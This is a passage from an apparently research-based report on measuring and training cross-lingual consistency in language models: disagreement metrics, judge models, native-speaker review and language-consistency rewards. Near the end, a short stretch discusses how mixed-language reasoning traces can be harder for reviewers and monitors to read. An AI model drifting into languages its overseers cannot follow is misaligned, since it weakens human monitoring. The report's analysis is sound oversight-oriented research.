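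An exact repeat also can't show how much of the change comes from rewording. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026), a study of reasoning traces, therefore compares an English question with an English paraphrase. For every model and dataset tested, the two English traces agreed more closely than English and non-English traces did, so rewording alone didn't explain the difference between languages. Adding a paraphrase to the test above would take little extra work, and it matters most for advice.

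### Is it just noise?

Setting the model's temperature to zero to remove the randomness, so that it always picks the most probable next token, can introduce other errors. Piratla and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash when the Indian organization Kreeda Bharti was established. At the default temperature, its answers averaged 1991.7, close to the correct 1992, but at zero it answered 1986 every time.

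In one study, researchers sampled ten answers to each question and pooled them. They estimated that pooling made the answers in different languages match for 90% to 95% of questions. These results suggest that most of the gap between languages in factual answers is noise, although one of the two tests put questions and answer options in different languages, which people rarely do.

Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about AI agents. They gave models the same tasks in up to 41 languages and compared the sequences of tools the models chose, such as search, translate or calculate. They ran everything twice to compare agreement within a language with agreement across languages. Randomness had hidden part of the gap between the two. Setting the temperature to zero raised same-language agreement from 0.70 to 0.84 on a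 scale from 0 to 1, but raised cross-language agreement only from 0.60 to 0.61.

Both results can be right. Agents often translated non-English tasks into English first, a step English tasks don't need. That difference in method persists without randomness and needn't change the final answer. To test factual consistency, a tester should therefore pool several answers and see whether the excess shrinks. If the agent's behavior matters too, the tester should also compare its actions.

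### How published measures compare

Several published measures are close to the disagreement rate. *MuBench* (2025), a benchmark in 61 languages, reports the share of questions on which a model picks the same option in two languages, whether or not that option is correct. This share is one minus the disagreement rate, and it has no repeat baseline.

Mazumder and colleagues divide the number of questions a model gets right in both languages by the number it gets right in at least one. In the example, that is 126/154, or 0.82. This score depends heavily on accuracy. A model that was right 90% of the time in each form, with unrelated mistakes in the two forms, would also score 0.82 (0.81/0.99).

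Agreement can also be high by chance. Two unrelated sets of answers, each 70% right, would match on correctness 58% of the time. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) corrects for this with a version of Fleiss's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between raters. A model that always chooses the same option gets a perfect score under simple matching but zero on this measure. The measure also includes invalid answers, because dropping them makes a model look more consistent than it is.

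Mukherjee and colleagues' measure is the closest to the one described here, but it divides instead of subtracting:

retention = agreement across languages / agreement within a language.

They chose a ratio because a model that can't reproduce its own behavior can show only a small gap. Of the four models they compared most closely, Qwen3-235B had the largest gap with ordinary randomness and the smallest at temperature zero. By the ratio, all four kept 71% to 73% of their same-language agreement at temperature zero. These figures overstate consistency because tool sequences for unrelated tasks already agreed more than half the time. After correcting for this, retention was about a fifth as high.

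The table applies these measures to the 200 questions, assuming the repeated English run also scored 70%.

| Measure | English and mixture | English repeated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference in accuracy | 0 | 0 |
| Disagreement rate | 14% | 6% |
| Right in both / right in either (Mazumder and colleagues) | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Agreement corrected for chance (kappa) | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Retention (Mukherjee and colleagues) | 0.91 | 1 |

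The subtraction is easier to explain, since 8 points means 8 extra changed answers per 100 questions. Its weakness is that a very erratic model can have a small excess. Publishing both disagreement rates along with the excess solves this, because readers can then calculate the ratio.

RankC, which Jirui Qi, Raquel Fernández and Arianna Bisazza introduced in 2023, compares how a model ranks a fixed list of possible answers. *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) explains that RankC measures how much the rankings overlap in their top one, top two, top three and so on, with much more weight on the top of the list. With three candidates, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so swapping the first two answers gives a score of 0.33, while swapping the last two gives 0.88. RankC can detect a change in preference before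 the model's top answer changes, but it needs the model's internal probabilities, which many companies don't provide. *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?* (2025) applies RankC to single-language and mixed versions of the same statement.

A tester who can't see those probabilities can estimate them by asking a question repeatedly. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) describes collecting ten answers at each of two temperatures, with varied wording, and measuring the distance between the distributions of answers in two languages.

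A developer who improves a model also needs to know whether it became more consistent or just more accurate, since two right answers always agree. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) separates these effects by grouping pairs of answers by whether both, one or neither is right, then measuring how often the old method's answers agreed in each group. Applying those rates to the share of the new method's pairs in each group gives the consistency expected from accuracy alone. One new method in the study scored 6 points above that prediction.

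### Reply language, refusals and tone

A single score would be hard to interpret because a low one could mean either a wrong answer or a correct answer in the wrong language. Zhao and colleagues therefore measure language compliance, accuracy and consistency separately.

Reply language is scored as the share of replies in the language that bilingual users expect. A second measure should count replies that contain odd mixtures or stray foreign words. Oh and colleagues found that their pass rate misses these replies.

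For refusals, the tester can reuse the disagreement rate and its repeat baseline, counting harmless and harmful requests separately. *IndicSafe* instead reports the share of prompts for which every translation receives the same safety label. That standard gets stricter as languages are added. If each of twelve versions independently matched the usual label 97% of the time, all twelve would match for only 69% of prompts. Comparing two forms at a time keeps the standard the same however many languages are tested.

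Tone is the hardest to score, and software that compares wording is little help because it doesn't measure whether one reply is kinder or blunter than another. *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) compares Claude's replies in six languages by their overlap in short sequences of letters. Average similarity to the English reply ranged from 0.049 for creative writing to 0.250 for questions about language. It was higher for French than for German, probably because French shares more vocabulary with English.

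Bilingual readers can judge that directly. For the café plan, they could rate how good the reply makes the business's chances sound and, separately, how polite the reply is, without knowing which form of the prompt produced it. Only the rating of the business's chances has to match across forms.

### What can spoil the test

Asking a model to turn existing English questions into mixed-language ones is convenient, but the results may be unnatural, as some of CodeMixQA's were. A better method is to collect questions that bilinguals have actually asked in mixed language, then write English and Hindi versions of them.

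Comparing mixed-language results only with English results hides the effect of mixing. In Mazumder and colleagues' tests, results with mixed languages were slightly worse than with English alone but much better than with the Indian languages alone.

Translation errors look like inconsistency. If translating a question into Hindi accidentally changes its meaning, a good model should answer it differently. Winata and colleagues had a native speaker rate how well the Toba Batak mixtures kept the original meaning, and the averages were between 2.5 and 2.7 out of 5, so a model's changed answers to those questions are weak evidence about its consistency.

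Even professionally translated collections can have mismatched rows. Mukherjee and colleagues rejected five collections because the same row held unrelated sentences in two languages. In a sixth, the items were ordered differently across languages, so matching by row number would have paired only half of them correctly.

The software that extracts answers can fail too. In the agent study, GPT-OSS-120B often wrote "We will use Translate" instead of using the required format, and the software found no actions in 76.4% of the model's runs. Two empty records count as identical. The model therefore got the highest raw consistency scores in the study, although its measured accuracy was below 2%. Showing it two examples of the format raised that accuracy 26-fold. Testers should therefore publish the share of unreadable answers for each form.

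### Language labels

Automatically scoring which language a reply is in requires a program that recognizes that language. Bush and colleagues couldn't use langid.py, a common one, because it doesn't include Papiamentu/o. It has to label a Papiamentu/o reply as some other language, so a correct reply would count as a failure.

A newer program, GlotLID, covers more than 1,600 languages, including Papiamento. But in standard use it gives one label per text and can't distinguish the two islands' spellings. One student ended a long Papiamentu sentence with the Dutch for "policy/education inspection", which a single label would not have shown. Bush and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini list the languages in each message, then corrected its labels by hand. Many messages were still too short to tell Papiamentu from Papiamento, so they merged the two.

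Word-by-word labels can catch mixing, but small error rates add up over a message. Even with the 93.3% word accuracy that Lin and Jurgens achieved, more than half of 11-word messages would contain at least one wrong label if the errors were independent. Their labels for whole texts were only slightly more accurate, at 94.2%. Mislabeling one word in the middle of an English passage also creates two false switches, which distorts any measure that counts switches, as some versions of the code-mixing index do.

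### Model judges

For longer replies, researchers often have another model decide whether two answers match. This works well for short facts. Winata and colleagues' judge agreed almost perfectly with GPT-4.1 (kappa = 0.95), although both models could be making the same mistakes.

Finer judgments are less reliable. In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026), two model judges gave different detailed labels to 88 of 300 responses. That sample contained many suspected failures, so disagreement may be lower on ordinary replies. In Lin and Jurgens's study, the model's fluency ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.45 with the reference scores. That may be enough to detect a trend across thousands of texts, but not to judge whether a single reply sounds natural.

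Judges can also be inconsistent across languages, as Xiyan Fu and Wei Liu found in a 2025 study cited in *When Languages Disagree* (2026). Piratla and colleagues' judge made slightly more errors outside English. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 2% of replies to English questions and 6% of replies to mixed ones, and the model's answers never change. The apparent disagreement would be about 8% between the forms and 4% between English repeats. The 4-point excess would come entirely from the judge's errors, and it is half the size of the excess in the 200-question example. Repeating the mixed form would remove most of it if the errors were random, but not if the judge misjudged the same replies every time.

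Piratla and colleagues reduced this problem by separately analyzing questions whose answer is a year, since simple software can check those answers. A tester can do the same with dates, numbers and multiple-choice answers, and use the judge only for replies that need it.

### Where native speakers are needed

Software can compare two dates, but people who use both languages need to write or approve the mixtures, confirm that all versions of a question mean the same thing, and decide which language the reply should be in. Fluency in one language isn't enough, because someone who speaks only Hindi may find any English jarring. The reviewers should also come from the community being tested, since people in Delhi and Leicester may mix Hindi and English differently.

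Reviewers should read complete questions as well as templates. Mazumder and colleagues' 2,619 questions in each language came from about 100 templates. Ten student volunteers checked the templates instead of every question, spending one to two hours per language. This saved a lot of work but could miss errors that appear only when software inserts a name. One Hindi question about the Kingdom of Sicily contains *Sisili ka samrajya ki*, which should use *ke* instead of *ka*. A model would probably understand the question, but a Hindi speaker would notice the mistake immediately.

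Bilingual reviewers should also check a random sample of the judge's decisions in every form, including pairs it marked as matching. If they read only the reported disagreements, they will catch its false alarms but not the changes it missed.

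## Can consistency be trained, and what does it cost?

Developers can usually train for a behavior that software can score, and software can fairly easily check which language a reasoning trace is in. Early tests suggested that making a model reason in the user's language greatly reduced its accuracy. In newer experiments, accuracy fell by only a few percentage points on average when the model got enough practice, though some models lost far more. Training models to reply in the right language and to understand mixed-language text has also helped, but those experiments are smaller.

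### Rewards for staying in one language

After R1-Zero mixed languages, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward when it trained R1:

language-consistency reward = target-language words in the trace / all words in the trace.

DeepSeek added a reward for language consistency to the reward for a correct answer. To measure the effect on performance, it trained a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, with and without the consistency reward. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model's language consistency gradually got worse without the reward. With it, consistency stayed stable, math scores were about the same, and coding scores were slightly lower. DeepSeek accepted the lower coding scores because people prefer reasoning they can read.

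*Magistral* (2025), a paper from Mistral, describes a yes-or-no version of the consistency reward. In early runs, the model mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. Mistral then translated 10% of its English training problems into six other languages. Software removed formulas and code, then identified the language of the problem, the reasoning trace and the answer. If all three matched, the attempt earned an extra 0.1, on top of 0.1 for correct formatting and 0.9 for a correct answer. The model learned to follow the user's language with little mixing, even in languages outside those six.

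Magistral still scored 4.3% to 9.9% lower on translated versions of AIME 2024, a difficult math competition, than on the English version. This gap doesn't isolate any effect of the bonus on accuracy, because the questions were also in other languages.

*Language-Adaptive Hint Guidance* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes LANG, a training method that gives an attempt 1 point if the reasoning trace and answer are in the question's language, the format is right and the answer is correct. Otherwise, the attempt gets 0.

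If a model answers a Korean question correctly and 90% of the words in its trace are Korean, DeepSeek's formula gives 1 point for the answer and 0.9 for the language, or 1.9 in total. LANG gives 1 if its language detector accepts the trace as Korean and 0 otherwise. The detector may miss a few scattered English words but detect a whole English paragraph.

*Think Natively* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used a harsher rule to train M-Thinker, a pair of models for multilingual math. An attempt lost a point if the detector found any other language. The table compares the four rewards, assuming correct formatting and 1 point for a correct answer under DeepSeek's formula.

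| Attempt at a Korean question | DeepSeek-R1 | Magistral | LANG | M-Thinker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, trace all Korean | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Correct, trace 90% Korean | 1.9 | 1.0 or 1.1 | 0 or 1 | −1, or 1 to 2 |
| Correct, trace all English | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong, trace all Korean | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Magistral's bonus is small enough that a model may still do better by switching to English. Let k be its chance of a correct answer when it reasons in Korean, and e its chance when it reasons in English. The average reward is 0.2 + 0.9k for Korean and 0.1 + 0.9e for English, so Korean pays better only if

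e − k < 0.1 / 0.9 ≈ 0.11.

If English improves accuracy by more than about 11 percentage points, training favors English despite the bonus. The other three rewards favor Korean regardless of the accuracy gap, but the model can't learn from LANG's reward until some Korean attempts succeed.

### How much accuracy do strict rewards cost?

Zhang and colleagues trained two small models distilled from R1 on math problems in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai. A correct attempt in the right language earned 1 point, plus up to 1 more if its steps matched the model's own English reasoning on the same problem, as judged by a larger model.

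They compared this with training that rewarded only correct answers, and with training that used a bonus like Magistral's. The table shows averages on MMATH, a set of 374 math problems in ten languages. "In language" means the trace and the answer were both entirely in the question's language.

| Training | 1.5B: in language | 1.5B: correct | 7B: in language | 7B: correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
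| Original model | 21.0% | 37.3% | 25.6% | 58.6% |
| Correct answers only | 15.5% | 50.0% | 18.2% | 65.4% |
| Correct answers and 0.1 bonus | 18.6% | 48.0% | 75.1% | 58.6% |
| M-Thinker, first round | 91.8% | 39.9% | 96.9% | 58.9% |
| M-Thinker, second round | 89.5% | 44.6% | 96.9% | 63.7% |

Comparing the first round with training on correct answers only gives the fairest estimate of the drop in scores, because both used the same problems. Keeping to the question's language lowered scores by about 10 points in the small model and 7 in the larger one. In the small model, the strict language rule alone lowered scores by about 14 points, and the comparison with English reasoning recovered about 4.

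Zhang and colleagues write that their method almost overcomes the trade-off. After the second round, the larger model answered 62.2% of questions correctly and in the right language, while the original answered 58.6% correctly, regardless of language. This is an improvement for users, but the second round involved extra training, which might also have helped a model free to reason in English.

The paper also reports nearly 100% language consistency. That holds for most of the languages but not for Arabic, which wasn't in the training data. Final consistency in Arabic was 82% for the larger model and 11% for the smaller one.

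The 0.1 bonus failed in the small model, which never stayed in the question's language except in English and Chinese. The 11-point threshold may help explain why. In the small model, M-Thinker's first round was on average 14 points less accurate across the five training languages than training on correct answers alone. In the larger model, the average gap was 9 points. The larger model's biggest gap was 13 points in Korean, the only training language in which the bonus had no effect on that model. The threshold doesn't explain the result for Portuguese in the small model, where the bonus failed even though the gap was only 7 points.

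Strict rewards have the opposite problem. If a model can't yet solve problems in Thai, every Thai attempt may score zero, and training can't tell which attempts were better. LANG therefore starts by giving the model a worked solution in the same language, written by R1. It shortens this hint as training continues:

share of the hint shown = ½ (1 + cos(πt / T)),

where t is the current training step and T is the step at which hints end. The model sees the whole solution at the start, half of it midway and none at the end. T comes later for groups of languages in which the model takes longer to succeed. When Fan and colleagues left hints of a fixed length in place throughout, the model came to depend on them and produced long, repetitive answers without them.

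On MMATH, a 7B Qwen 2.5 model trained with LANG answered 28.6% of questions correctly and in the right language. Training with a language reward but no hints reached 26.3%, and training without a language reward reached 3.3%. Most of the gain on this measure therefore came from the language reward, and the hints added a little more.

A model trained with a language reward can still drift out of some languages. When Zhang and colleagues tested a May 2025 update of the full-size R1 on MMATH, the model stayed in the question's language only half the time, and 14% of the time in Vietnamese. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that two 7B models became less consistent in many languages as problems got harder. A developer who checks only easy problems could therefore overestimate how well the training worked.

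### A larger study finds a smaller gap

The evidence for a steep trade-off came largely from models with little or no training in the language they had to reason in. Qi and colleagues, for example, found losses of 7 to 15 points on hard questions when they steered existing models into a requested language. The losses could be smaller for models trained to reason in that language.

In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) tested this on nine models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model separately in 11 languages, and once in all of them together, on automatically generated puzzles that got harder as the model improved. A correct answer earned 1 point, and could earn another half point for its format and half a point for reasoning in the rewarded language. That language was English in one version and the language of the prompt in the other.

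When tested in the languages they had trained on, models rewarded for reasoning in English did so 91% of the time, and models rewarded for reasoning in the prompt's language did so 95% of the time. English reasoning was more accurate, but only by an average of 1.3 to 4.1 points, depending on the model. The gap was much larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French, Chinese, Japanese or German.

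These averages leave out the hardest cases. A reward can't reinforce a language the model never uses, so the researchers rewarded reasoning in the prompt's language only if the model already used that language in at least 2.5% of its traces. For most of the post-trained Qwen3 models, this left either Chinese alone or Chinese, German and Russian. The smallest Gemma model also had a much larger gap than the average, with reasoning in English scoring more than 10 points higher on easy math in several languages.

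Training made some models worse. A Gemma model with 4 billion parameters became less accurate on easy math after it learned to reason in Bengali, while the same training with English reasoning improved its accuracy. The smallest Gemma model showed the same pattern in Swahili.

But reasoning in the user's language was only one cause of such losses. Even with a reward for English reasoning, training the 4B Qwen3 model in a single language lowered its accuracy on hard math by an average of 15.7 points in that language and 20.7 points in the others. Training on English prompts mostly avoided this. Training on all 11 languages together, with a smaller share of English prompts, helped less. Qwen3 models trained only on Swahili or Telugu puzzles also got much worse at unfamiliar tasks with English content, but kept their abilities in the training language.

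A developer training a model to reason in Hindi should therefore probably keep plenty of English problems in the training data and test the result in many languages. Dobler and colleagues ran each configuration only once and used the same settings for all, so some of the losses might disappear with better tuning or a repeat run.

The performance loss from reasoning in the user's language now looks much smaller than it did in 2025, at least for well-supported languages. Estimates still vary: besides M-Thinker's loss of 7 to 10 points, Dobler and colleagues cite another 2026 study that found losses of up to 10 points in Chinese and German. The puzzles may have been easier than competition math, or the models may have had more useful training on them. None of these experiments shows how much the strongest models of late 2026, which are much larger, would lose.

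### Teaching a model which language to reply in

When a user mixes languages, there is no simple target to train the reply toward, so Oh and colleagues taught OLMo 3.1 with examples. They built 1,079 pairs of replies to mixed Korean-English prompts. In each pair, the preferred reply was in the matrix language and the rejected one wasn't. When the model didn't produce a suitable preferred reply on its own, they told it which language to use. They then applied direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred reply in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one.

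All the training prompts had words from one language inserted into a sentence in the other. The table shows how often the model replied in the expected language before and after training, including on kinds of prompts it hadn't trained on.

| Prompt | In training? | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English sentence, Korean nouns | Yes | 57.4% | 66.3% |
| Korean sentence, English nouns | Yes | 99.3% | 99.7% |
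| English sentence, Chinese nouns | No | 32.5% | 49.1% |
| Chinese sentence, English nouns | No | 97.4% | 95.9% |
| Korean instruction, English text | No | 77.8% | 84.0% |
| English instruction, Korean text | No | 47.9% | 43.8% |

The gain on English sentences with Chinese nouns is encouraging, because the training data contained no Chinese. The model seems to have learned something more general than when to avoid Korean. The paper's main text gives slightly different figures for some of these results, but they support the same conclusion.

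As the last row shows, though, a user who writes "Summarize this" above a Korean article was slightly less likely to get a reply in the right language after the training. The obvious next step is to add pairs in which the instruction and the pasted text are in different languages, with separate examples for summarizing and editing. Training on 1,079 pairs improved the model's behavior, but it still failed on a third of English sentences with Korean nouns.

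### Teaching a model to understand mixed text

Mohamed and colleagues trained Llama 8B on about 14,600 examples made from TED Talk transcripts. In each example, the model received an English passage and its translation into Arabic, Chinese, French or German, and had to combine them by replacing English nouns. The training task was to write mixed text, but the researchers tested whether it helped the model understand such text.

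Before training, the model's accuracy was 0.59 in English and 0.48 in English with Arabic nouns. Training raised the accuracy with Arabic nouns by 0.04, which recovered a little over a third of the loss. French had the smallest gain, at 0.03. The test covered only one model and one kind of mixing, putting foreign nouns into English, which is the direction models find hardest. It doesn't show how much training would help with a Hindi sentence containing English nouns.

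Lin and Jurgens carried out a broader set of experiments, called ENCORE, on how models mix languages in their reasoning. They fine-tuned three models in seven languages, including Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba, using six kinds of training examples:

- ordinary sentences to translate into English;
- exam questions to translate into English;
- reasoning entirely in the prompt's language;
- reasoning entirely in English;
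- mixed reasoning that a stronger model had produced by itself; and
- mixed reasoning made by swapping random steps of an English trace for translations.

Some combinations weren't practical, which left 120 fine-tuned models. The two translation tasks most reliably changed how the models mixed languages, even though they contained no reasoning. After training on ordinary sentences, the models chose more accurate words when they mixed languages and switched less densely. The four kinds of reasoning examples changed almost nothing. These results make sense if models often switch languages to translate the question, as they did in the CORE traces.

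Translating ordinary sentences also raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.1) in the languages with the least data. This change was 3.3 points higher than the change in Hindi, Indonesian and Malay, which suggests that accuracy fell slightly in those three. A developer would want to check for this drop before using the method for Hindi speakers.

The same training made the models more likely to leave the prompt's language when they began reasoning, raising the odds by about 45%. Lin and Jurgens count this as an improvement because it went with more correct answers, but a language-consistency reward would penalize it. Better translation skills might therefore improve a model's answers while making its reasoning harder for some users to read.

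Each ENCORE prompt was in a single language, so the experiments don't show whether translation practice helps a model understand a mixed message. It seems worth trying, since a model that translates Hindi well should have less trouble with the Hindi part of a mixed sentence.

### Mixing languages on purpose

Some researchers encourage mixed reasoning because it can be more accurate. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) describes the KO-REAson models, which switch freely between English and Korean while they reason. Their developers collected 5.79 million Korean questions posted online, had Qwen3-32B write mixed-language reasoning for them, and trained on the best 260,000 examples. Mixed reasoning outperformed both English-only and Korean-only reasoning. Its advantage over Korean-only reasoning was larger on reasoning-heavy tasks, and its advantage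 over English-only reasoning was larger on tasks that needed knowledge of Korean culture.

A more radical method is to let the model explore many languages during training. In *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a model attempt each math problem five times. The model chose the language for one attempt, and the researchers assigned random languages for the other four. They rewarded only correct answers and correct formatting. This raised a 7B Qwen model's average score on four English tests from 63.9% to 70.6%. Similar training with reasoning only in English raised it to 66.8%. Trying several languages apparently helped the model find better ways to solve problems, even when the question was in English.

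KO-REAson's traces mix Korean and English, which the developer chose in advance, so a company could plan its reviewers and monitor tests around those two languages. For a reviewer who reads both, a trace that keeps Korean legal or cultural terms in Korean may be clearer than one that translates them. Someone who reads only one of the languages would still miss part of the argument, and the model's higher accuracy doesn't show that a monitor can follow the mixed text.

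Wu and colleagues' model can choose its reasoning language when people use it, which makes it harder for reviewers to predict which languages they will need to read. A developer might be able to let a model explore many languages early in training and later reward the ones reviewers can read, but the second stage could undo some of the gain from the first.

### What is the target when the prompt is mixed?

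Language-consistency rewards assume that each prompt has one language. This was true of the training problems in the experiments above, but many real messages mix languages. The question about the slow laptop has six Hindi words and seven English ones. If the model reasoned in the same proportions, DeepSeek's formula would give it 6/13, or 0.46, with Hindi as the target and 7/13, or 0.54, with English. M-Thinker's rule would give it −1 if the detector found both languages.

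If the developer chooses Hindi as the target because it supplies the grammar, the formula would still reward the model for replacing "battery" and "upgrade" with Hindi words that the user would never say. Choosing English because it supplies more of the words could reward a reply in the wrong language. In a longer conversation, the developer also has to decide whether the target changes as soon as the user switches languages.

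Separate targets for the reply and the trace would be better. The reply's target can stay the matrix language, but the trace's reward could be the share of words in languages its intended readers know. If they know Hindi and English, a trace that is 60% English, 38% Hindi and 2% Chinese would score 0.98. This would discourage drift into Chinese without penalizing ordinary mixing. It would also let the model reason entirely in English, which is fine for a bilingual reader but not for someone who knows only a few English words.

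Preference pairs like those Oh and colleagues used are another option, because bilingual people can choose the better reply without having to express their judgment as a formula. This method would work for replies and short reasoning summaries, but few people could compare thousands of full reasoning traces.

### Rewarding the same answer in every language

Keeping a model in one language doesn't ensure that it gives the same answer in another. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026), in *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, trained for that directly. They started with 1,000 English math questions and had the model translate each one into other languages. It then answered every version 32 times. The reward for an answer y was

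reward = log(share of all answers, across every language, that equal y).

Suppose 75% of the answers to a problem are 18 and 25% are 20. An attempt that answers 18 gets a reward of −0.29, and one that answers 20 gets −1.39, so training pushes the answers in every language towards 18. The method needs no answer key, but it works only if the most common answer is usually right, because it rewards a shared mistake as strongly as a shared correct answer.

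On grade-school math, average accuracy rose from 33.1% to 40.9% for a 1.5B Qwen 2.5 model, from 44.2% to 59.3% for a 7B model, and from 55.2% to 76.9% for a 14B model. The 7B model's answers also agreed more often, both within each language and between languages. But accuracy fell by 2 points in English for the 1.5B model and by 2 points in Swahili for the 7B model.

Each problem in these tests was written entirely in one language, so the tests don't show whether the training would make a model consistent in mixed conversations. Extending the training to cover them would be fairly simple. For each question, the developer could add a version that mixes languages naturally and a conversation that switches languages just before the question, then reward agreement across all the versions. Bilingual speakers would need to check a sample of the mixed versions, because a mistake in one could teach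 the model to ignore a real difference in meaning.

The method suits questions with short answers that should be the same everywhere. Using it on a question such as which number to call for an ambulance would be a mistake unless every version of the question named the country. It also can't handle the café plan without a way to compare two long replies.
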